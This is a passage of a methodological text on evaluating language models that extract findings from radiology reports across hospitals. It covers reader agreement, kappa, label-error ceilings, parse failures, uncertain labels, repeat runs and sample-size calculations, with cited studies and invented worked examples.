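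| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 95,582 | 44,839 |
| Percent agreement | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| Positive agreement | 79.4% | 85.6% |
| Negative agreement | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The published percentages imply that at centre 1 both radiologists flagged about 3,800 reports and only one of them flagged a further 1,980. So they disagreed on a third of the reports that either of them flagged, although their overall agreement was 97.9% and AC1 would have been 0.98. The same two radiologists agreed better at centre 2, where errors were slightly rarer, so prevalence can't explain the improvement. The errors there may have been easier to spot, or the radiologists may have had more practice by then.

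Averaging over many fields brings back the same problem. Suppose readers agree on 90% of the answers in ten fields that matter, and the team adds 30 fields for conditions that never occur in its reports. Agreement over all 40 fields rises to 97.5%, although agreement on the original ten hasn't changed. A pooled kappa is less prone to this inflation, but as Menzner and Leidner show, it is an average that weights each field by 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of reports in which the field is positive. A field that is positive in half the reports therefore counts about 13 times as much as one that is positive in 2%, so a good overall kappa can hide poor agreement on a rare but dangerous finding.

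### Whether reader agreement caps the model's score

Many papers treat reader agreement as a ceiling on a model's performance. Dahl, Rama and colleagues (2021), in *Neural classification of Norwegian radiology reports*, suggest that a radiologist's own consistency "may in practice represent an upper limit". The argument is partly right, and a little algebra shows which part.

Take a yes-or-no field. Let *a* be the share of reports that the model gets right and *r* the share that the labels get right. The model matches the label when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since there are only two answers. If their errors are independent of each other,

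measured accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*).

A model that is right on 98% of reports scores 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932 against labels that are 95% right. Against labels that are 90% right, it scores 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.884. If the first set of labels came from one hospital and the second from another, the model's measured accuracy would be almost five points lower at the second hospital, even though its true accuracy is the same at both.

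Even a perfect model would score only *r*, the accuracy of the labels, but this cap is higher than the agreement between readers. Two readers who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of reports. A model with their accuracy would also score 90.5% against either of them, and the model that is right 98% of the time scores 93.2%. Under these assumptions, a model scores above reader agreement when it is more accurate than a single reader.

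Adjudication raises the cap on the model's score further. If a third reader of the same accuracy settles every disagreement, the final labels are right 99.3% of the time, and the 98% accurate model scores 97.3% against them. Reader agreement measured before adjudication is still 90.5%, so it is a poor guide to the cap.

A team can also use the formula in reverse. From 90.5% agreement between two readers, it can infer that each is right about 95% of the time. From a measured accuracy of 0.932 against one reader, it can infer that the model's true accuracy is (0.932 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.98. This gives a rough check on whether poorer labels could explain a drop in measured accuracy between two hospitals, but it depends too much on the formula's assumptions to replace the measured score.

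One of those assumptions is that readers err equally often on positives and negatives. For rare findings, the cap on F1 can be much lower than the cap on accuracy. Suppose readers again make independent errors, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. These are the same values as the model's in the earlier prevalence example.

| | 20% of reports positive | 2% of reports positive |
|---|---|---|
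| Percent agreement between two readers | 95% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Positive agreement | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| F1 of a perfect model scored against one reader | 0.94 | 0.65 |

The readers are equally careful at both hospitals. At the second, half of a reader's positive labels are false, as half of that model's were, so a model that makes no errors scores an F1 of 0.65. A low kappa at a hospital where the finding is rare therefore doesn't prove that the readers were careless, but it is good reason to suspect that the positive labels are unreliable. Real readers probably give fewer false positives when a report doesn't mention the finding, so the drop would usually be smaller. The remedy is to adjudicate the labels, concentrating on the positives.

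### Errors that readers and models share

Independence is the weakest assumption, because hard sentences are hard for everyone. In a yes-or-no field the general formula is

measured accuracy = 1 − (model's error rate) − (labels' error rate) + 2 × (share of reports on which both are wrong).

Suppose readers mislabel 50 of 1,000 reports and a model makes 20 errors. If the errors are independent, about one report falls in both groups, and the model scores 0.932 against the readers' labels. If all 20 of the model's errors fall on reports that the readers also got wrong, it scores 0.970. A worse model that makes exactly the readers' 50 mistakes scores 1.000, because each mistake matches the label and counts as correct.

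Readers and the model can easily make the same error on hedged wording. If both label "cannot exclude pneumonia" as "present" when the codebook calls it "uncertain", the error raises the model's score and goes unnoticed. Two readers who both make this error will also have a high kappa, because agreement shows that readers apply a rule consistently, whether or not it is the codebook's rule.

Dahl and colleagues found evidence of shared errors. A radiologist at a Norwegian hospital labelled 13,506 reports on children's CT scans by whether they described anything abnormal. Three months later, the same radiologist relabelled 500 of them, and a clinician who had first discussed 100 other reports with the radiologist also labelled those 500.

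| | Reports labelled differently | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, second time | 34 of 500 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Clinician | 48 of 500 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The two tended to differ from the original labels on the same reports, and the correlation was strong. One borderline report described a child's liver as seeming "somewhat large", which a radiologist can reasonably call abnormal on one day and normal on another. Of the 34 changes, 26 went from normal to abnormal, which looks more like a shifted threshold than random slips.

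Dahl and colleagues trained three systems on the radiologist's labels. The best, a small neural network, had an F1 of 0.93 on 1,351 reports kept back from training. This matched the radiologist's own consistency, which Dahl and colleagues took as the upper limit for a system. The real limit was probably a little higher. If the 34 changes were random slips, about half would have been in the first round, so the original labels would have matched the radiologist's settled judgement on 96% to 97% of reports. A system that had learned that judgement perfectly could have reached that accuracy, compared with 93% for the radiologist's second round and 93.6% for the network.

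The network had also learned from about 12,000 labels by one person, so part of its score comes from matching that person's threshold for "abnormal". The clinician, who reads such reports to treat patients, had a slightly different threshold. A prompted model tested at a held-out hospital doesn't have this advantage unless its prompt reflects the readers' habits.

### Scores near and above reader agreement

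The broadest comparison of language models with reader agreement is by Spaanderman and colleagues, who tested 15 models with six styles of prompt each. They had reader agreement for four of their six tasks, one of which was in two languages. The table gives the best-ranked combination of model and prompt for each, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Reports | Agreement between readers | Best model and prompt |
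|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, Dutch | 0.88 (0.85–0.91) | 0.85 (0.84–0.86) |
| Melanoma pathology, Dutch | 0.76 (0.73–0.79) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| Soft-tissue tumour pathology, English | 0.73 (0.67–0.79) | 0.76 (0.73–0.79) |
| Soft-tissue tumour pathology, Dutch | 0.68 (0.62–0.74) | 0.70 (0.66–0.73) |
| Sarcoma pathology, Czech | 0.78 (0.76–0.81) | 0.76 (0.73–0.79) |

Only the brain MRI reports come from radiology, and there the model scored slightly below the readers. Spaanderman and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of the task often sets the ceiling, and the pattern fits: where readers agreed less, models mostly scored less. But the averages cover fields that behave very differently. These are some of the brain MRI fields:

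| Field | Agreement between readers | Best model and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fazekas score (damage to the white matter) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Any brain infarct | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Microbleeds present | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Number of infarcts in the cerebellum | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Abnormality on SWI (a scan sensitive to traces of blood) | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the last two, because two final-year medical students agreed far better than the model did. Microbleeds are among the main findings on SWI, so the high score on one field and the low score on the other may come from how the prompt defined the SWI field. A team that compared only 0.85 with 0.88 would miss a problem that a better definition might fix.

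The melanoma result, 0.81 for the model against 0.76 for the readers, is the only one in which the model's interval lies wholly above the readers'. One medical student labelled all 1,252 reports, and a PhD student independently reviewed 120 of them. The model therefore matched the medical student's labels more closely than the PhD student did, but on a different and much larger set of reports. The comparison does not measure any specialist's accuracy.

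Balanced accuracy, which Spaanderman and colleagues used for fields with fixed categories, also adds noise. It averages the sensitivity for each category, so a category with three reports counts as much as one with a hundred. With 120 reports, a couple of disagreements can change the result a lot. For the presence of metastases in a lymph node, the readers' agreement was 0.60, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.72, while the model scored 0.92.

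Free-text fields, which the soft-tissue tasks include, have a different weakness. Another model scores them by how similar two phrases are, and it gave "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" a similarity of 0.96. This kind of measure inflates the scores of both readers and models. Spaanderman and colleagues give this example and advise fixed categories where negation matters.

Two choices in the study also favour the models. The team chose the best of 90 combinations using the same reports that supply its score. In the liver-tumour task, where the best score was 0.95, the team revised the reference labels after the prompts had exposed gaps in them. Revising bad labels is sensible, but the revised labels are no longer an independent reference for scoring the model.

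Even with good labels, agreement between two readers is the wrong comparison for a model scored against their consensus, because the consensus is a cleaner target than either reader. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the best model had an F1 of 0.94 against the consensus at centre 1, while the radiologists' positive agreement with each other was 0.79. The consensus confirmed 4,431 reports as containing errors. If these included all of the roughly 3,800 reports that both radiologists had flagged and none that both had passed, the consensus upheld about 630 of the 1,980 reports that only one had flagged. The radiologists' original labels would then have a pooled F1 of about 0.89 against the consensus, which would cut the model's lead from 15 points to about five.

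The readers also had an advantage over the model because they wrote the consensus themselves, and they were senior. Three radiologists with three to ten years of experience looked for the errors in 300 of the reports, and they found and correctly classified 45% to 67% of the errors. Whether a model performs at "human level" therefore depends a good deal on which readers a study recruits.

A fair comparison between the model and a human reader needs another reader who took no part in making the reference labels. That reader labels the same reports using the same codebook, and the team scores both the reader and the model against the reference labels with the same measure. If the model scores higher, it follows the codebook more closely than that reader does. It could still share the reference readers' mistakes, and matching a human reader is only one of the conditions for putting a model to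 use.

### Agreement among models

Because readers are expensive and a second model costs little to run, the fourth hospital in the running example might run several models on its archive and take their agreement as a sign that the answers are right.

Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *Med-AR*, ran the largest version of this check among the studies described here. They needed detailed labels for two public collections of chest X-rays to train and test image classifiers. Seven language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, extracted findings from the same 1,000 reports. In about 98% of report-label pairs, no model marked the finding. Two models could disagree on every remaining pair and still have about 98% raw agreement, so Prabhu and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which averaged about 0.83 between two models.

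Much of the remaining disagreement was about what to call a finding. Because the models could add findings of their own, they produced 5,586 different labels in total, and only 193 came from all seven models. For example, one model would write "effusion" where another wrote "pleural effusion". When the team grouped related labels under broader headings, the average kappa rose to 0.87. Fleiss' kappa for all seven models ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 across the clinical groups and was 0.56 for the open-ended "other findings".

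The label "artifacts" was a different kind of problem. At least one model used it in 228 reports, but four or more models agreed on it in only 92. GLM 5.1 tended to add the label alongside devices and tubes it had already listed. Comparing models is a good way to find fields like this one, which the prompt defines badly, before paying a radiologist to label them.

Prabhu and colleagues had no expert labels for these reports. They state that their comparison measures how reproducible the extraction is and can miss errors common to all the models, so agreement between the models can't show that the answers are right. They used the output of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, as training labels and describe the result as weak supervision.

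Shared errors matter more among models than among human readers. If seven models were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 99.7% of the time. But language models learn from much of the same text and receive the same prompt, so they can make the same errors. Suppose the prompt says nothing about inference, and all seven turn "patchy opacity at the left base" into "pneumonia: present". The vote is unanimous and kappa doesn't reveal the error, but every label breaks the codebook's rule on inference. If such phrases appear in 5% of a hospital's reports, adding models that make the same error cannot raise the vote's accuracy above 95%.

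The models are most likely to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar local wording. The fourth hospital can still learn something from comparing their answers. If the same models agreed much less on its reports than on those from the three tested hospitals, after allowing for differences in prevalence, it would have good reason to suspect a problem. If they agreed just as well, it would still need its own readers to label a sample, including reports on which every model gave the same answer.

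## Scoring the model hospital by hospital

Once every hospital has its reference labels, the team can run the frozen system and count its errors. The first table it publishes should have one row for each finding at each hospital, with the counts as well as the scores. This invented example uses 500 reports from each of three hospitals, the third of which is an outpatient clinic:

| Hospital | Finding | Positive reports | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
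|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pleural effusion | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 0.95 |
| A | Pneumothorax | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 0.90 |
| B | Pleural effusion | 150 | 141 | 9 | 9 | 0.94 |
| B | Pneumothorax | 30 | 27 | 3 | 3 | 0.90 |
| C (clinic) | Pleural effusion | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 0.86 |
| C (clinic) | Pneumothorax | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.44 |

A real table also needs the number of reports that readers labelled uncertain and the number for which the model gave no usable answer. The column of positive reports shows that the 0.44 is based on four reports. Finding one more pneumothorax would have raised it to 0.60.

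Published studies often pool the hospitals instead. *Comparative performance of large language models in structuring head CT radiology reports* (Takita, Walston and colleagues, 2025) evaluates three commercial models on 3,949 Japanese emergency reports. The main results combine three hospitals, and a supplement compares them. Haemorrhage inside the skull appeared in 5.8% of reports at the first hospital, 46.2% at the second and 28.5% at the third. The first hospital supplied 45% of the reports but only 12% of the haemorrhages. A model could miss half of that hospital's haemorrhages, find 95% of the others, and still have a pooled sensitivity of 0.90.

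The hospital can also matter more than the choice of model. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* covers a different task, spotting errors in reports, at three institutions. The open models' mean accuracy was 0.47, 0.33 and 0.42, and the commercial models beat them by at most three points. A table comparing only open and commercial models would have hidden the difference between institutions, which was the largest in the data.

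### Micro-averages and macro-averages

A micro-average adds up the counts from all the rows and computes one score from the totals. A macro-average computes a score for each row and takes the mean. In the invented example, the micro-averaged F1 is 0.92 and the macro-average over the six rows is 0.83. If the team first pools the hospitals and then averages the F1 scores for the two findings, it gets 0.90, and an abstract could report any of these three scores as "the F1".

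The micro-average mostly reflects common findings at hospitals with many sick patients. Effusions make up 270 of the 324 positives in the example, and the clinic has only 24 positives, so a failure there hardly changes the micro-average. The macro-average gives the clinic's four pneumothoraces as much weight as hospital B's 150 effusions. This makes the failure visible but the average unstable, since it would rise from 0.83 to 0.86 if the model found one more pneumothorax.

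The two averages can also disagree about which system is better. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) compares language models with ImaGenome Silver, an existing set of automatic labels, on whether a finding has improved, worsened or stayed the same. These are the F1 scores for one of the models, MedR-R1:

| | ImaGenome Silver | MedR-R1 |
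|---|---|---|
| No change | 82.1 | 84.6 |
| Improved | 76.6 | 74.9 |
| Worsened | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| Micro-average | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Macro-average | 77.1 | 76.6 |

The model did better on "no change" and worse on the two answers that a doctor is more likely to act on. The differences are small compared with their confidence intervals, so the table doesn't prove that either system is better. But a team that looked only at the micro-average would have chosen MedR-R1.

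A macro-average also needs a rule for findings that never occur at a hospital. If no report is positive and the model marks none, F1 is zero divided by zero. Some software records this as 0, which penalises the model for a correct result. It is better to leave the finding out of that hospital's average and state how many findings were left out.

A model can also score well per field when most of its reports need correction. In the Munich test by Puttkammer and colleagues, trainees left 83.7% of the X-ray fields unchanged, but only 39 of 513 X-ray reports (7.6%) needed no change. For CT the figures were 92.0% and 25.6%. Empty fields also raised the scores. A measure of word overlap between the output and the corrected version was 84.0 for X-ray reports, but 74.2 after the team left out fields that were "not mentioned" in both versions. The score per field is enough for a researcher who wants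 one finding per patient, but not for a hospital that wants complete records.

### One prompt at six US centres

Mana Moassefi of the Mayo Clinic and her colleagues ran one of the few tests of a single prompt at many hospitals. *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025) went online in May 2025 and appeared in print in February 2026. The six centres, as Diagnostic Imaging lists them, were the Mayo Clinic, Massachusetts General Brigham, Emory University, the Moffitt Cancer Center and the University of California's San Francisco and Irvine campuses. Each collected 500 reports, 100 for each of five diagnoses:

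- liver metastases on abdominal CT
- subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) on head CT
- pneumonia on chest X-ray
- fracture of the cervical spine (the neck) on CT
- progression of glioma, a brain tumour, on MRI.

Ridley reports in *LLMs perform well for annotating radiology reports* that the team wrote the prompt at the Mayo Clinic, then sent all six centres a script containing it. Each centre ran the script on its own reports. The model chose from a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" or "no", and the script compared the model's answers with labels from local investigators. The team combined the accuracies and concluded that the prompt was highly consistent across centres and diagnoses.

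An earlier conference abstract, Moassefi, Folio and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multi-Institutional Radiology Report Annotation*, has a table with results from four of the centres. These are eight of its eleven rows:

| Centre | Model | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest for one diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.936 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Mayo Clinic | Llama 3.1 70B (second entry) | 0.904 | 0.85–0.94 |
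| Mayo Clinic | Llama 3.1 7B | 0.620 | 0.04–0.95 |
| Massachusetts General | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.932 | 0.82–0.99 |
| San Francisco | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.910 | 0.78–0.99 |
| San Francisco | GPT-4o | 0.926 | 0.77–0.99 |
| San Francisco | Llama 3 | 0.844 | 0.66–0.93 |
| Emory | Llama 3 70B | 0.657 | 0.41–0.90 |

The header of the original table puts the average last, but the first figure must be the average, because in ten of the eleven rows it is the mean of the other five. It is less clear which diagnosis each of the other figures belongs to. In the header's order, pneumonia would score 0.99 at both San Francisco and Massachusetts General, but Klenske, covering Moassefi's later talk for the bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America, describes pneumonia as one of the harder diagnoses because reports word it ambiguously. The ranges are therefore safer to use than the figures for individual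 diagnoses.

The results support a narrow version of the team's conclusion. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B averaged between 0.90 and 0.94 at three large academic centres. But its scores varied within each centre. At San Francisco, the model was wrong on 22 of 100 reports for one diagnosis and on one of 100 for three others.

Emory's score of 0.657 is hard to reconcile with high consistency, and the older model is only part of the explanation. At San Francisco, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 70B raised the average by about seven points. If San Francisco's Llama 3 was also the 70B version, which the table doesn't specify, Emory still scored 19 points lower with the same model. Emory's older reports, larger group of radiologists, local labels or answers in the wrong format could all have contributed, but the table doesn't include enough information to separate their effects.

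According to the journal version, all six centres used the same model, which removes one of these explanations. However, its abstract reports comparable performance with Llama 3.1 70B at only two centres besides the one that compared eight models. According to Diagnostic Imaging's account of the later talk, performance still varied between centres after the team harmonised the method.

The prompt came from the Mayo Clinic, so that hospital was not held out. The model did almost as well at Massachusetts General, which suggests that the Mayo Clinic's advantage was small.

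The larger gap is between accuracy on 100 selected reports and precision in routine use. If half of the 100 reports were positive and the model had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.93, its precision in an archive with 2% positive reports would be only 0.21. The conference abstract doesn't state how many reports were positive, so readers can't repeat this calculation with the real figures or check how well a model that always answered "no" would have scored.

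### Answers that the software can't read

The small Llama 3.1 model at the Mayo Clinic had an accuracy of 0.04 on one diagnosis. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the cause was probably the format of its answers. Models sometimes wrote a long explanation instead of the short answer, and Moassefi and colleagues counted these responses as wrong, although they report that the explanations were usually correct.

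In their test at seven Japanese institutions, Kikuchi and colleagues instead excluded every sentence lost to a parse failure. The last column below multiplies their accuracy by the share of sentences that were parsed, which gives the score if every excluded sentence counts as wrong.

| Model | Sentences lost | Accuracy, lost sentences left out | Accuracy, lost sentences wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.55% | 0.813 | 0.809 |
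| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.01% | 0.806 | 0.790 |
| ModernBERT (classifier) | none | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| JMedRoBERTa (classifier) | none | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.48% | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.48% | 0.797 | 0.737 |
| BERT (classifier) | none | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.33% | 0.783 | 0.765 |

Llama 3.2 1B leads the BERT classifier by one point under the first rule but trails it by five under the second. Llama 3.2 3B falls from second place to fourth.

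The effect is larger at single hospitals. Llama 3.2 1B failed on 11 of the 40 reports from the institution that used markers such as "[#1]". Its published accuracy there, 0.722, leaves out those reports and is almost the same as the 0.719 at another institution where no report failed, so readers need the failure counts to see that the two institutions have different problems. If the 11 lost reports were of average length for that institution, counting them as wrong would lower the 0.722 to about 0.52.

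The main score should count a lost answer as wrong, because a hospital that runs the system will not get that answer. The team can add the score on readable answers, next to the share that was readable, for hospitals that plan to have a person handle the failures. Puttkammer and colleagues published both versions for choosing report templates, where the system sometimes returned nothing:

| Reports | Best templates chosen, all reports | Best templates chosen, reports with output |
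|---|---|---|
| X-ray (602) | 80.9% | 83.4% |
| CT (217) | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| MRI (59) | 69.5% | 85.4% |
| Ultrasound (26) | 61.5% | 94.1% |

Ultrasound has the best result in the last column only because the system returned nothing for nine of its 26 reports.

The worst way to handle a missing answer is to record it as "absent." If a finding appears in 2% of reports, a model that gave no answer for any report would then be 98% accurate. The failure would show up in its sensitivity, which would be 0% because every positive report would count as a miss.

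Forcing the model to use the required format prevents most failures but can change its answers. Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models on a related task, choosing the right scan from 100 request forms. With a fixed schema, the share of forms with every choice correct fell from 76% to 53% for GPT-5-Thinking and rose from 53% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It hardly changed for the open models. Radiologists judged all the free-form answers by hand but checked the structured ones only where they differed from the reference, so some of the change may come from the marking. Extraction is also a simpler task than choosing a scan. Still, a team can't assume that a score obtained without the format restriction will hold with it, and should score the system in the form that hospitals will use.

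### Scoring uncertain labels

If readers have recorded "uncertain" as its own value, the team can publish a table of every combination of reference label and model answer. This invented one covers pneumonia in 500 reports from one hospital, with "not mentioned" merged into "absent":

| Reference label | Model: present | Model: uncertain | Model: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present (40) | 34 | 5 | 1 |
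| Uncertain (60) | 20 | 36 | 4 |
| Absent (400) | 2 | 8 | 390 |

The same answers give very different F1 scores, depending on the rule:

| Rule | F1 |
|---|---|
| Uncertain counts as present | 0.93 |
| Uncertain counts as absent | 0.71 |
| Reports left out if either the reader or the model was uncertain | 0.96 |
| F1 for the value "uncertain" itself | 0.66 |

This model's main weakness is that it sometimes marks uncertain findings as present, as it did in 20 of the 60 uncertain reports. Counting uncertain as present treats all 20 errors as correct, and leaving out the uncertain reports removes them from the test. Counting uncertain as absent makes all 20 false alarms.

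The team should choose its rule before it sees the scores and apply it at every hospital. The third rule will exclude more reports at hospitals where radiologists hedge more, so those hospitals' scores will cover a smaller and easier part of their archives.

Takita and colleagues counted any mention of a possible haemorrhage or fracture as positive. Their review of the errors linked only two missed haemorrhages to phrases such as "possible" or "cannot be ruled out", but linked 69 false alarms to phrases such as "cannot be identified", which rule a haemorrhage out. Even with possible findings counted as positive, the models still had to separate doubt from negation. The study also left out 25 reports that described a dense area on the scan without interpreting it. That was reasonable, since the readers could not assign a label, but a hospital's archive will contain such reports and the model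 will label them anyway.

### Running the model more than once

A language model can give different answers when it reads the same report more than once. Much of this variation comes from deliberate randomness in how the model chooses words. Users can usually reduce that randomness, but some variation can remain. Takita and colleagues set the randomness to zero and still ran every combination of model and prompt three times, then averaged the scores.

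An average score can stay the same between runs even when the answers change. Suppose a model labels 1,000 reports twice and makes 50 errors each time, but only 30 of the errors are the same. Accuracy is 0.95 in both runs, yet 40 reports get different labels. A researcher who selected patients using the first run's labels would get a partly different group using the second's. The team should therefore report the score of each run and the share of answers that changed between runs, for each finding at each hospital. If that share is much higher at one hospital, its reports probably contain wording that is ambiguous to the model.

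The two entries for Llama 3.1 70B at the Mayo Clinic differ by three points, as much as the difference between centres. The abstract doesn't explain why there are two entries, and the settings may have differed. Without repeat runs at each centre, we can't tell how much of the difference between centres is variation that also occurs within a single centre.

Repeat runs do not add evidence about new reports, so the uncertainty of the score depends mainly on how many reports there are. In *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, Bosbach, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4.0 choose a diagnosis for each of 23 teaching cases ten times, and ten human readers each diagnosed every case once. Answers to the same case tended to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.247. By the formula for hospitals with similar reports,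 the 460 answers are therefore worth about 81 independent ones. The model was right in 95.7% of its answers and the readers in 86.5%, but the majority answer was right in 22 of the 23 cases for both.

At least one repeat run should come later, because a provider can alter a model between runs. Atlanoğlu and Gedik (2026), in *Large language models in radiology exams*, gave four models 100 multiple-choice questions and asked them again a week later. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.872 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and only moderate for Grok-4 and ChatGPT-5. Answering exam questions is harder than finding "no pneumothorax" in a report, so extraction should be more stable, though perhaps not for hedged findings.

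Some teams run the model several times and keep the most frequent answer. A score obtained this way applies only to hospitals that will also run the model several times. In the study by Takita and colleagues, a prompting method of this kind gave no clear gain over a plain prompt. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on haemorrhage, F1 was 0.97 with this method and 0.98 with the plain prompt.

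## How much one test set can show

A model's score on 500 reports would have been slightly different on another 500 from the same hospital, and perhaps very different on 500 from elsewhere. Labelling more reports from the same hospital reduces the uncertainty about the model's score there, but a team can learn how much the score varies between hospitals only by testing the same system at several. Most published confidence intervals cover only the first kind of uncertainty, and readers at other hospitals can easily assume they cover both.

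### How many positive reports a test needs

Suppose the model finds 57 of 60 pneumothoraces. Its sensitivity is 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.98. Such intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The examples in this section are invented, and their intervals use Wilson's formula, which works well for proportions near 0 and 1. If the model finds 285 of 300, its sensitivity is still 0.95, but the interval narrows to 0.92–0.97. Reports without a pneumothorax don't enter the calculation, so adding thousands of them would not change either interval. At a hospital where 2% of reports state a pneumothorax, the team needs about 3,000 reports to collect 60 positives and about 15,000 to collect 300.

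Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, start from the interval a team wants and work back to the sample. For sensitivity the formula is

number of reports = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (*SE*² × prevalence)

where *SE* is the standard error, equal to the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92. They suggest a width of at most 0.1. The table applies their formulas to the model from the earlier prevalence example, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98.

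| Reports needed for an interval 0.1 wide | 20% of reports positive | 2% of reports positive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 365 | 3,650 |
| Precision | about 530 | about 9,950 |
| Specificity | 38 | 31 |

Precision requires the most reports to measure at the second hospital. The model marks fewer than 4% of the reports there as positive, so a random sample includes few that can be used to estimate precision. About half of those marks are wrong, and estimating a proportion near one half requires the largest sample for a given margin of error.

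The specificity row is misleading, because an interval 0.1 wide is far too imprecise for a rare finding. If the true specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.98, precision at the second hospital would fall from 0.49 to 0.39. To know specificity to within half a percentage point, the team needs about 3,000 negative reports. F1 has no formula this simple, so Whittle and colleagues try one sample size after another until the interval is narrow enough.

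Small test sets also make it easier to claim success. Some studies call a model validated if the new confidence interval includes the original score, a criterion that Van Calster and colleagues say lacks scientific support. Suppose the original sensitivity was 0.95. If the model finds 54 of 60 positives at a new hospital, or 90%, the interval is 0.80–0.95 and the model passes. If it finds 270 of 300, also 90%, the larger sample narrows the interval to 0.86–0.93 and the model fails.

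### Several labels from one report

Sample-size formulas assume that labels are independent. A test with 500 reports and 14 fields yields 7,000 labels, but the labels in one report tend to be right or wrong together. If the model's output fails to parse on ten reports, it loses all 140 of their labels. Treating the labels as independent gives a loss rate of 2%, with an interval of 1.7% to 2.4%. But each failure affects a whole report, so the interval should be calculated from ten failures in 500 reports, which gives 1.1% to 3.6%.

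The earlier formula for hospitals with similar reports also works for labels from the same report. Statisticians call its denominator the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of labels per report and *r* is the correlation between them. Parse failures have a correlation of 1, so the design effect is 14 and the 7,000 labels are worth 7,000 / 14 = 500. Ordinary errors are less closely linked, but even a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 2.3 and leaves about 3,040 labels' worth of information.

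With 20 answers per case, Bosbach and colleagues had a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.247 = 5.7, so their 460 answers were equivalent to about 81 independent ones. Allowing for clustering made their main comparison nearly inconclusive. If the answers are treated as independent, the model's nine-point lead over the human readers has an interval from 4 to 14.5 points. In the analysis that allowed for clustering, the model's odds of a right answer were 3.4 times the readers', with an interval from 1.07 to 11.0, where 1 would mean no difference.

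The model's own accuracy of 0.957 has the same problem. Its published interval, 0.92–0.98, is calculated as if ten runs on 23 cases gave 230 independent answers. But the runs agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa was 0.94), so repeating them added little information. The majority answer was right on 22 of 23 cases, which gives an interval of 0.79–0.99.

Bosbach and colleagues also plotted accuracy as the answers accumulated, and wrongly took its settling after about 50 answers as evidence against a small-sample fluctuation. A running average over a fixed set of cases always settles at that set's own average, so it can't show what another 23 cases would have given. Their advice to add cases before adding readers is sound. Answers from the same reader were essentially uncorrelated, so the difficulty of the case mattered much more than who was reading it.

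A cluster bootstrap gives a confidence interval for F1 that accounts for the clustering of labels within reports. A program draws 500 reports at random, with replacement, from the 500 in the test set, keeping all the labels for each report. It calculates F1, repeats the draw and calculation perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. If some patients have several reports, the program should draw patients instead. If the team sampled extra reports with a rare finding, the program should draw separately within each sampling group and keep the weights.

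Few radiology studies do this. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 246 studies published through 2024. Of the 82 that compared three or more models or human readers, only 11 used a statistical method designed for such a comparison, and five of those used a statistical model that can estimate the clustering.

### Seven hospitals and an eighth

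None of this measures how much accuracy differs between hospitals. Kikuchi and colleagues published an accuracy for each of their seven Japanese institutions, which makes an estimate possible. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B, their best model. The last column gives a confidence interval for each institution, calculated from its sentences alone as if they were independent.

| Institution | Sentences | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
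|---|---|---|---|
| A | 552 | 0.855 | 0.82–0.88 |
| B | 489 | 0.816 | 0.78–0.85 |
| C | 285 | 0.754 | 0.70–0.80 |
| D | 421 | 0.884 | 0.85–0.91 |
| E | 484 | 0.805 | 0.77–0.84 |
| F | 715 | 0.817 | 0.79–0.84 |
| G | 531 | 0.742 | 0.70–0.78 |

The accuracy over all the sentences was 0.813, with a published interval of 0.796–0.829. The accuracies at four of the seven institutions lie outside that interval. The interval correctly describes the model's accuracy on this mixture of institutions, but a hospital that reads it as the range to expect on its own reports could be badly misled.

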